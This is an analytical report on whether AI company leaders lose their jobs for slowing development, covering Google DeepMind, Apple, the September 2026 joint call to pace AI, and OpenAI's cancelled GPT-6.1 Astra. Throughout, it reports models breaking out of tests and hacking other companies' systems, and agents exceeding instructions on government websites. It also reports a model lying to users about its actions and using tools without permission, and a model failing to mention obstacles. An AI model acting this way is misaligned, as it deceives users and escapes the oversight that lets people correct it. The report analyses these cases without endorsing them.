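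All of these proposals were for the whole industry, and none committed Google to train or release a model later than it could. A 30-day review would delay each release slightly, but it would apply equally to every leading company, so Google would fall little further behind its competitors. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis had also spent months explaining the plan to the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other laboratories, who he said agreed with it at a high level. With that support, he was not taking a great risk by proposing it publicly.

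None of the accounts of the change describes a quarrel between Brin and Hassabis over safety, and Kavukcuoglu had taken charge of Gemini's development long before Hassabis's essay appeared. The timing still invites suspicion, and the two men may well have disagreed about how fast to go. Brin wanted more resources for recursive self-improvement, while Hassabis warned in his essay that self-improving systems would need robust safeguards.

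Hassabis's new job is further evidence that Google did not remove him for his views. Google asked him to work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters", which gives him a grander title and more time to argue for a slower pace. A company that wanted him to stop making that argument would be unlikely to do that. He was still in the post when he endorsed the joint call for a slowdown in September.

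But the change reduced his ability to act on those views. As chief executive, he could have asked for a longer safety review of a Gemini model or moved computing power from capability research to safety research. He is now chair and advises the people who make those decisions. If a standards body asked Google to slow down, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu would decide how to respond, and Pichai told staff to accelerate when he gave Kavukcuoglu the job. So a company can lose a cautious leader's restraint even if nobody meant to remove it.

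### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

Hassabis had tried for years to get DeepMind more freedom from Google. When Google bought the laboratory in 2014 for about $650 million, the founders got Google to promise, according to 新智元, that it would set up an independent ethics board, never use the technology for military purposes or surveillance, and let DeepMind operate with considerable independence.

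The promises did not last. By the same account, the ethics board met once before Google replaced it with a general set of AI principles. Google later sold cloud services to armed forces, and in April 2026 it made a deal that lets the US military use its technology. Axios reported that several employees publicly said they had resigned over that deal.

Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman tried to secure the third promise by leaving Google. According to PWS's summary of a book by the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, they spent three years on the legal work and recruited Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, who was willing to put up $1 billion. 新智元 puts the whole plan at $5 billion and describes a proposed board of three directors from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses, and the talks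 ended in 2021.

A majority on that board would have been five votes. If DeepMind's three directors had backed Hassabis, Alphabet could have removed him only with the votes of at least two of the three independent directors. In 2026, Pichai did not have to persuade anyone outside Alphabet.

But votes might not have been enough, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023. An independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to pay for its computing. Alphabet expected to spend $175 billion to $185 billion on capital investment in 2026 alone, at least 35 times the value of the exit plan. PWS suggests that the failure to break away became Hassabis's greatest advantage, because Alphabet's money meant he did not have to raise funds or prepare to list a company's shares. The chief of an independent DeepMind might have been safer from dismissal, but their choice of pace might have mattered less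 because the laboratory could not have afforded to stay at the frontier.

### Jeff Dean's reason for leaving a listed company

Dean founded his new company, Discovery Loop, with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him. According to Nolan, Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions not purely in the company's financial interest. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors some freedom to make such decisions.

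After almost 27 years at Google, Dean knew well how a listed company makes decisions, and he evidently thought that duties to shareholders ruled out some decisions. But he did not say that Google had stopped him from slowing AI development. Discovery Loop aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. If it succeeds, AI will probably improve faster. This fits the prediction that leaders who are protected from shareholders can depart from the consensus in either direction.

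Dean is still partly under Google's influence. Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing power. The founders had the idea only weeks before they left and had no staff or office when they announced the company, according to *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026). A company this new can choose any purpose, but it will find it hard to defy Google while it depends on Google's computers.

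### Apple's late assistant and Tim Cook's succession

Apple was further behind than Google, partly by choice. It spent about $13 billion on capital investment in its 2025 financial year, while Alphabet spent about $91 billion in calendar 2025. These figures cover much more than AI, but most of the gap comes from the data centres Google was building to train and run models. Apple makes most of its money from devices, and in January 2026 it agreed to base the next version of its voice assistant, Siri, on Google's Gemini models instead of relying only on its own.

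Apple seems to have kept its spending low for commercial reasons, though low spending can also be a way to slow development deliberately. Apple could rent a good model for far less than it would cost to build one, and it avoided a huge investment in data centres that might not pay off. It never presented its low spending as a way to make powerful AI safer.

Apple's other delays were clearly not deliberate. In June 2024 it advertised a version of Siri that would draw on personal information and carry out tasks across apps. In March 2025 it postponed those features because they did not work reliably enough. Tim Cook, the chief executive, then took Siri away from John Giannandrea, who ran Apple's AI work, and gave it to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of Apple's headset. In December, Apple announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and would retire in 2026. It hired Amar Subramanya,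 an engineer who had worked on Gemini, to lead much of Giannandrea's work in a more junior post.

Apple took Giannandrea's most important product away from him within weeks of its delay, though it later called his departure a retirement. Of all the changes at the two companies, this is the clearest penalty for falling behind. He was also penalized for failing to deliver something Apple had promised, so a leader who had never announced a date might have fared better.

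In July 2025, when Apple's shares had fallen about 16% since the start of the year, Walter Piecyk and Joe Galone of the research firm LightShed Partners called for Apple to replace Cook as chief executive. They saw him as a specialist in logistics and wanted someone focused on products. They also warned that missing out on AI could damage the company for years. Like Pichai's critics, they had no power to remove him. The shares recovered later that year.

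On April 20, 2026, Apple announced that Tim Cook would hand over the job of chief executive to John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, on September 1. Cook was 65 and had held the job for almost 15 years. Fortune (2026) reported that the directors approved the change unanimously after what the company called a "thoughtful, long-term succession planning process". Cook stayed on as executive chairman, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

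The board had little reason to punish Cook. During his tenure, Apple's market value grew from $348 billion to roughly $4 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Tim Cook is stepping down as Apple CEO after nearly 15 years*. Arthur Levinson, who chaired the board, called his leadership "unprecedented and outstanding" in a statement quoted by Hola, but boards also praise people they have pushed out. The handover is better evidence, because Apple gave more than four months' notice, had a successor ready and kept Cook in a powerful role, all of which would be unusual in a forced exit.

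Cook's departure was most likely an ordinary retirement from the chief executive's post. Directors who mainly wanted to punish a lag in AI, or to repair it quickly, would more likely have chosen a successor with experience of building AI. Apple's board chose Ternus, a 50-year-old who oversaw the products that bring in about 80% of Apple's revenue. AI probably did affect the board's thinking about the future. Ternus matches LightShed's request for a leader who knows products, and *Tim Cook to step down as Apple CEO* (Oelofse, 2026) describes him as taking over while Apple prepares for an industry change driven by AI.

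### Who paid for being late

At both companies, the person who ran AI gave up control of it, while the company's chief executive stayed or left on good terms. This is roughly what one would expect, because Pichai and Cook could point to profits from search, phones and other businesses. A late AI model was only part of their record, but it was a much larger part of Hassabis's and Giannandrea's. Hassabis and Giannandrea also each had a superior who could move them without a shareholder vote or a public fight.

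The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed in a different way, because AI is their whole business and their boards can't as easily blame a separate head of AI. The two companies also have no iPhone or search engine to cover their costs during a slow year. Cook's experience suggests that a chief executive can stay out of the race in AI spending and keep the board's confidence, but not for long unless the company has another source of profit.

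The cases give some support to the prediction that companies punish executives for falling behind, whatever the reason. Giannandrea's is fairly strong evidence that delays hurt an executive's standing, and Hassabis's is weaker because he seems to have wanted a different job. Neither case can test whether motive matters, because neither man chose to delay. Giannandrea's product was late because it did not work, and Gemini 3.5 Pro was late because it was not good enough.

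Google and Apple therefore provide almost no evidence about how investors and boards respond to deliberate slowing. The Google case would be a test only if Hassabis had held back a ready, competitive Gemini model for safety reasons, against the wishes of Pichai or Brin. None of the reporting on his departure describes him doing so.

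## The joint call to slow down in September 2026

On Saturday, September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceXAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said publicly that AI development should go more slowly. None of them had lost their jobs by early December, but they had spoken as a group, days after a public scare, and had promised little. How much this should reassure other cautious chief executives depends on why the four spoke and what their companies did afterwards.

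### From the staff letter to Coxon's resignation

Many of the companies' own staff had already shown support for a slower pace. On July 28, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, so their employees took little risk by signing it. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, because society might "need the option to buy time" (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet.

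OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face that month. Over the following weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed more cases in which their models had broken out of tests and hacked into other companies' systems. *Ten days that changed the course of AI*, a Reuters reconstruction, reports that most of these attacks had happened months earlier without the developer noticing (Bensinger and Seetharaman, 2026). On September 3, OpenAI admitted that it was increasingly unable to control or even monitor its systems, but released a new model, Astra, anyway.

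On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI laboratories were "gambling with our lives". His posts spread far beyond the industry. By the end of that week, members of Congress were pressing the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Altman told OpenAI's staff the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

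### What Amodei proposed

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on the morning of September 12. Its plan had three steps.

1. **Evaluators inside each company.** Outside specialists, such as the testing organisation METR, would get the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether a company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately. Its evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

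2. **Shared limits among companies in democracies.** The companies would agree on safety standards and on how fast capabilities could grow without adequate checks. Competition law makes this difficult, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can be illegal. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let them discuss safety. Constantin points out that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

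3. **Coordination between governments.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states, above all China. Until they did, Amodei thought that American companies could safely slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese ones.

The plan didn't require Anthropic to delay training or releasing any model. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping a promise to slow down, but their presence doesn't slow it. By publishing the essay, Amodei was therefore calling for everyone to slow down, not deliberately slowing Anthropic.

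### Nine hours of endorsements

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time. About an hour later, Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m., Demis Hassabis, by then DeepMind's chair rather than its chief executive, wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward".

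The four executives backed pacing in terms that left them a good deal of freedom. Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. Altman promised to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had, but said "we do not mean 'stopping'", according to Scott (2026), in *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call*. He conceded on Sunday that putting more effort into safety would involve a trade-off, which he thought worth making (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026)). Hassabis said that the details needed working through. Musk added no conditions and made no commitment.

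Altman also told Fortune, in an interview recorded the day before the essay appeared, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

### How share prices moved

Investors could first respond on Monday, September 14, when the broad American indices fell only slightly. The S&P 500 lost 0.48% to close at 7,619.98, the Nasdaq Composite lost 0.56% to close at 26,186.41, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost 0.29% to close at 52,421.20, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

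Chip companies did much worse. The Philadelphia semiconductor index fell 5.86% in its worst session since July. Nvidia lost 3.36% and Marvell 7.32% (정 (2026), in *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*). In Asia, the memory chip maker SK Hynix fell more than 6%, and SoftBank, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, fell about 10% (Sunil (2026), in *AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown*).

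But some of the largest buyers of AI chips gained. That morning, Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, according to *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted, because their sector, communication services, closed 2.79% higher. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slowed, these companies could stop building data centres and collect the profits from those they already had.

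If Luria is right, a joint slowdown could please some of the shareholders a cautious chief executive has most reason to fear. Alphabet could spend less without falling behind, because its rivals would be slowing too. A company that slowed alone would save the same money but might lose customers.

Markets had other bad news on the Monday of the slowdown call. Saudi Arabia had shut an important pipeline, and Brent crude closed at $105.68 a barrel. The yield on ten-year US government bonds briefly passed 5% for the first time since October 2023. Traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at about 90%. These events would have hurt most shares, so they can't easily explain why chip makers fell so much further than the market while their customers rose. The call, or Altman's decision to postpone the share sale, probably accounts for much of that gap.

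By October 22, the broad market had recovered, with the S&P 500 closing at 7,663.43 and the Dow at 52,867.98, both slightly above their levels before the call. The semiconductor index fell 6.7% that day, more than on September 14, but this time investors were worried about whether heavy spending on AI would pay off, according to EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026). Chip shares can evidently fall by about 6% without a call to slow down.

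Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was listed in September, so none of these prices directly show what their investors thought. SoftBank's fall comes closest, but SoftBank had learned the same weekend that it would have to wait longer to sell OpenAI shares on the open market, which might have upset its shareholders even if Altman had never mentioned pacing.

### Objections from analysts and the president

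Roytburg also reported that Dan Ives, a well-known technology analyst, expected a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to give Meta and other developers time to catch up. Ives added that China was not slowing down. Luria doubted that anything had changed, since no laboratory had announced a halt to training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down," he said. Neither analyst called for anyone to resign. A worried investor would probably take Ives's argument to a board, but the argument is much weaker if Meta and the other developers slow down too.

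President Trump called the alarm about AI a "hoax", said that a slowdown would only benefit China, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

Trump cannot dismiss the head of a private company, but his opposition made the second and third steps of Amodei's plan less likely because both needed the government's help. On September 29, he hosted Amodei, Musk, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Sundar Pichai and others at the White House (TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*). Six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead,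 project optimism and police yourselves." The companies had called for a slower pace two and a half weeks earlier, but the accord added checks on their work without limiting its speed.

### What happened to the four leaders

As of early December 2026, no director or major investor appears to have publicly demanded that any of the four resign over the call. Altman was still chief executive in October, when he described to OpenAI's staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed (The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*). Amodei was still running Anthropic on November 30, when he published a second essay on the subject.

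Three of the four had unusually little reason to fear dismissal. Amodei and his co-founders together held half of Anthropic's general vote. Musk held a SpaceX stake worth about $907 billion. Hassabis had already given up the chief executive's post. Altman was the most exposed because he had no comparable block of votes, though OpenAI's directors knew what had happened to the board that dismissed him in 2023. This fits the prediction that secure leaders deviate more, and it makes the group's survival weak evidence of how hired managers would fare.

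Their companies then did somewhat more than the sceptics expected:

- **Anthropic** began working with embedded evaluators and later announced its six-week delay to pretraining, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.
- **OpenAI** cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September.
- **Google and SpaceXAI** seem to have announced no delay for safety reasons.

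The two companies that slowed did so separately, on different schedules and for their own reasons, and the four laboratories had still not agreed on a common limit. In November, Leicht (2026) wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice, and that endorsing it was much easier than defending any particular way of doing it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's new steps but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

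### Did the leaders herd?

The herding models predict that leaders who are afraid to slow down alone will turn cautious together after a shock that observers blame on the whole industry. The timing of the call fits this prediction well, since it came four days after Coxon's resignation, when people were asking whether any of the laboratories could control their models. Amodei also argued that the blame should be shared. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and he acknowledged milder incidents at Anthropic.

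Altman's behaviour is also consistent with a concern for reputation. He told his staff that OpenAI might slow down with others, but publicly endorsed the idea only after Amodei had done so. In a commentary on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes repeats Anthropic's earlier statement that a pause by one laboratory would only change "who the front-runner is". But competition for customers alone could explain both companies' statements.

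Other facts fit the models less well. In the models, people who herd go against what they privately believe. But OpenAI had already halted some training on its own in August. Amodei had signed the July letter and Hassabis had published his own plan that month, so neither was abandoning an earlier position. Berkowitz wrote that Musk had pointedly stayed out of previous industry-wide calls, which would make him the likeliest imitator, but Musk had signed the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. These leaders seem to have said what they already believed once it had become safer to say.

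**Common new information** explains much of the agreement without assuming that the leaders copied one another. All four could read METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and they probably knew of incidents at their own companies that outsiders did not. Before Amodei's essay came out, Altman told Fortune that safety standards were "not at a place" to push capabilities much further. Common information explains the timing less well. Most of the alarming technical news arrived in July and August, and the executives could have learned little about their own models from Coxon's posts, which changed what the public and Congress thought. If the leaders had been responding to technical evidence alone, they might well have spoken in August.

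**Hopes for favourable regulation** could better explain the timing. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, everyone would know the call was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour.

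Amodei's later proposals count against the crudest version of this suspicion. In his November essay, he opposed a federal law that would broadly stop states from passing stricter rules, and said that obeying AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points. A company looking mainly for legal protection would want the opposite. Amodei may still have hoped for rules that a rich company could afford more easily than a small rival, but he could have hoped for that and been sincerely worried too.

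The simplest explanation for what the leaders said is that **saying it required little sacrifice**. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) observed that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. He also attacked Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Those supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties, but nobody could penalise Anthropic for ignoring its evaluators.

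That criticism was largely fair in September, when the firmest promise was to let in some evaluators. It became less convincing after OpenAI cancelled a release and Anthropic postponed a training run. OpenAI's decision to stay private for longer was also a sacrifice if safety was the real reason, though Altman may have had others. Karpf's reading still fits Musk well, because his endorsement was three words long and led to no announced delay.

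Several of these explanations are probably true at once. The leaders had seen similar evidence and already held similar opinions. The public scare made it safer to express those opinions and riskier to stay silent, and each leader could agree in a sentence or two without promising to slow down. Herding helps explain why they spoke on the same day, but it explains much less about why they held those views.

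The models also predict that shared caution fades along with the memory of the accident. Anthropic's delay came eleven weeks after the joint call, which suggests that at least one company was still cautious. But the alarm had had little chance to fade, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed six more unauthorised attacks within days of the call. A fairer test would be whether the companies still hold back models after a year without new attacks.

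## OpenAI in 2026: a cancelled release and doubts about the chief executive

Of the four leaders who backed a slower pace in September 2026, Altman had the least protection from dismissal. Some OpenAI shareholders had talked that spring about replacing him. Sixteen days after the joint call, OpenAI cancelled a model it had planned to release within weeks. If investors push out chief executives for slowing down, OpenAI is one of the likelier places for this to happen.

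### Who has been able to remove Altman since 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and kept a special class of shares that lets it appoint all of OpenAI Group's directors and remove them at any time. Those directors choose the chief executive, so the Foundation could replace them if they refused to dismiss Altman, or if they dismissed him and it wanted him back.

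The two boards were unlikely to disagree, because at first nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on OpenAI Group's board. Bret Taylor chaired both boards, and Altman was a member of both.

After the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI Group, the Foundation held 26%, and employees and other investors held the rest. But the restructuring gave neither Microsoft nor any other investor the right to appoint a director, so unhappy shareholders still had to persuade or pressure the board, as they did in 2023.

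The Foundation has a large financial stake in the company, whereas the three independent directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 held no equity. OpenAI hoped to go public at a valuation of around $850 billion, which would make each percentage point of the Foundation's stake worth about $8.5 billion. The Foundation would spend that money on charitable work, so its directors could believe that a costly delay would also harm the mission.

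The Foundation's safety and security committee can order OpenAI to halt a release even if the company's own rules would allow it. Delaware's attorney general accepted the restructuring on the condition that the committee have this power and that OpenAI Group's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. The second requirement gives directors a good legal answer to any investor who complains that a safety delay cost money. It doesn't protect the chief executive's job, because directors who wanted someone faster could still cite strategy as their reason for making the change.

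OpenAI can usually delay a model without any action by the board's committee. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, an internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and the committee oversees the decisions. Altman and his executives therefore normally decide when a model is ready. When OpenAI revised the policy in 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, which could let executives release models sooner.

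### Why some shareholders doubted Altman

In April 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that some shareholders had privately begun to question whether Altman should lead OpenAI through its planned public offering, and had suggested Taylor, the chair, as a possible successor. The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company* summarises their reasons.

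Altman's private investments were a key concern. He had reportedly asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he was a major shareholder. He had also pushed OpenAI to fund Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which his family office held a stake. Oninvest's *Some OpenAI shareholders ponder replacing Altman ahead of IPO* adds that investors found it hard to tell how such holdings might affect his decisions at OpenAI.

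OpenAI was also scaling back products that Altman had championed, including the video app Sora and an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran products, was moving resources to software for businesses. When Simo went on medical leave, she named four executives to cover, and Altman was not among them. OpenAI said Altman was concentrating on research, fundraising and computing capacity, according to Business Today (2026).

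Nobody is reported to have complained that Altman was too cautious. Such a complaint was unlikely anyway, because the article appeared about three months before OpenAI's first known safety pause of the year.

When safety did come up that spring, investors favored caution. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that OpenAI indefinitely postponed a feature that would have let ChatGPT write erotica. Its age checks made too many errors, advisers warned that it could become a "suicide coach", and both investors and staff raised safety concerns. Investors who objected to erotica may still want the next frontier model as soon as possible, since a more capable model helps a share sale that an embarrassing feature would threaten.

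Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, also thought Altman was going too fast. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI IPO Tensions* (2026), she doubted that OpenAI was ready to list its shares in 2026 and that slowing revenue growth could support his plan to invest about $600 billion in servers. The company reportedly left her out of some important discussions about infrastructure and capital. Her concerns were financial rather than about safety, but she argued for restraint and lost influence, while Altman kept his.

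The shareholders who doubted Altman did not try to remove him. OpenAI's leaders and major investors continued to support him, and Taylor called him "uniquely qualified to be leading this company". Shareholders had just suggested Taylor, the board's chair, as Altman's successor, so he could hardly have said anything else in public, and the quotation reveals little about his private opinion. It was still a bad sign for the doubters, because they could not vote for directors and Taylor was the person they most needed to convince.

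### A summer of pauses

OpenAI's releases had begun to slow before the company itself decided to slow them. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the Trump administration asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to let the government approve access customer by customer. A board is unlikely to fault a chief executive for delaying a model at the government's request, so this delay is weak evidence of whether boards replace executives who slow development.

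OpenAI itself imposed the delays that followed. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it halted some of its frontier training for two weeks. On August 7, it disclosed that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

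Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, did not follow. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause on August 18, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might now release models on different schedules while both prepared to go public. For a few weeks, Altman was in the most dangerous position under the herding models, because he was slowing down while his main competitor publicly declined to.

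OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its paused large reinforcement-learning run on August 28, once new security requirements were in place. The company concluded that Astra had reached the critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also called Astra its most aligned model so far. In one test, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so 56% of the time, while Astra never tried. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after it first disclosed the delay.

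On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that hours earlier the company had disclosed several incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents found developer keys for Department of Education data but gathered only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again as AI developed.

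### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two kinds of alignment test, which measure how well a model does what people want.

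One problem was deception, as GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. The other was what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. The two problems are worse together, because a user who doesn't know that a model has exceeded its instructions can't stop it from doing so again.

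Researchers raised the concerns during internal testing, and Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision. None of the reports names the person who made the final choice or mentions an order from the board's safety committee. Under OpenAI's own rules the decision belonged to its leadership, so Altman must at least have accepted it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but objected to a private company making it.

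The cancellation meets the definition of deliberate slowing because OpenAI had a more capable model that it could have sold and withheld it for safety reasons. It also had other reasons. Businesses don't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work and opens applications without permission, so GPT-6.1 Astra might have been a poor product even if it had posed no wider danger. The release would also have been awkward, coming days after OpenAI's agents made news for exceeding their instructions on government websites and on the eve of a White House meeting about AI.

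A shortage of computing power may have made the decision easier. Siddiqui (2026) reported on September 11, in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, that heavy use of Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company already turning customers away probably loses less by withholding a model that would attract more.

### What the cancellation cost

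OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but instead released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited at most two months longer for an improved model, and perhaps only a few weeks. In the meantime, OpenAI could sell GPT-6 Astra, which was 25 days old when the company cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI made these omissions much rarer by adding instructions to its coding agent. The company will evidently release a model that is less forthcoming than its predecessor in some respects if it considers the problem small enough or has a partial remedy.

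In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, OpenAI acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. By then, the company was monitoring models in most internal and external uses, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Shareholders also bear the cost of this monitoring. A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass it directly to customers, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* predicted that it would squeeze profit margins.

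OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so there is no market price to show how investors reacted to the cancellation. None of them appears to have objected in public. Altman had already postponed the public offering beyond 2026, which probably helped him, because the shareholders who doubted him in the spring were worried about who would lead the company through the offering, and that question was now less urgent. The delay may have annoyed investors who wanted to sell, but those who have to hold their shares for another year have little to gain from a public fight over the chief executive.

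### Whether anyone's job was in danger

Altman was still running OpenAI on November 30, when he and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. Jain had spoken for the company when it cancelled the model, which suggests that Jain was not in disgrace. No report suggests that directors considered punishing Altman or Jain for the delay.

The people who left favoured more caution. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned after three and a half years. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI rushed from one launch to the next without taking enough care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wanted the rigour people expect at nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it was continuing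 to strengthen its safety and security practices.

Robinson mainly objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a model, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "guarantees periodic failures", whose scale grows as systems become more capable. The cancellation five days earlier doesn't really address this objection. It is better to catch a bad model before release than afterwards, but OpenAI was still training models quickly, testing them and repairing the problems it found.

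OpenAI's release schedule supports Robinson. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. Even with one of these four models cancelled, OpenAI may still be moving faster than its own safety staff think wise. Robinson offers only one opinion, and people who resign in protest are usually more worried than colleagues who stay. But he saw 12 launches up close, so he is a better witness on this point than most.

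OpenAI had also reportedly dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, and nothing in the reports shows that the stated reason was a pretext. Because the three were researchers and not executives, their dismissals provide little evidence about what happens to a chief executive who slows development.

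### How much Altman's survival proves

Altman was still chief executive in early December, but less than ten weeks had passed since the cancellation, which is too short a time to learn much. At the ordinary dismissal rate of about 4.5% a year, 99% of chief executives would keep their jobs for ten weeks. If slowing development raised the rate tenfold, to 45% a year, 89% still would. Boards also tend to act after disappointing results, and a delay of a few weeks in the autumn would hardly have affected OpenAI's results yet.

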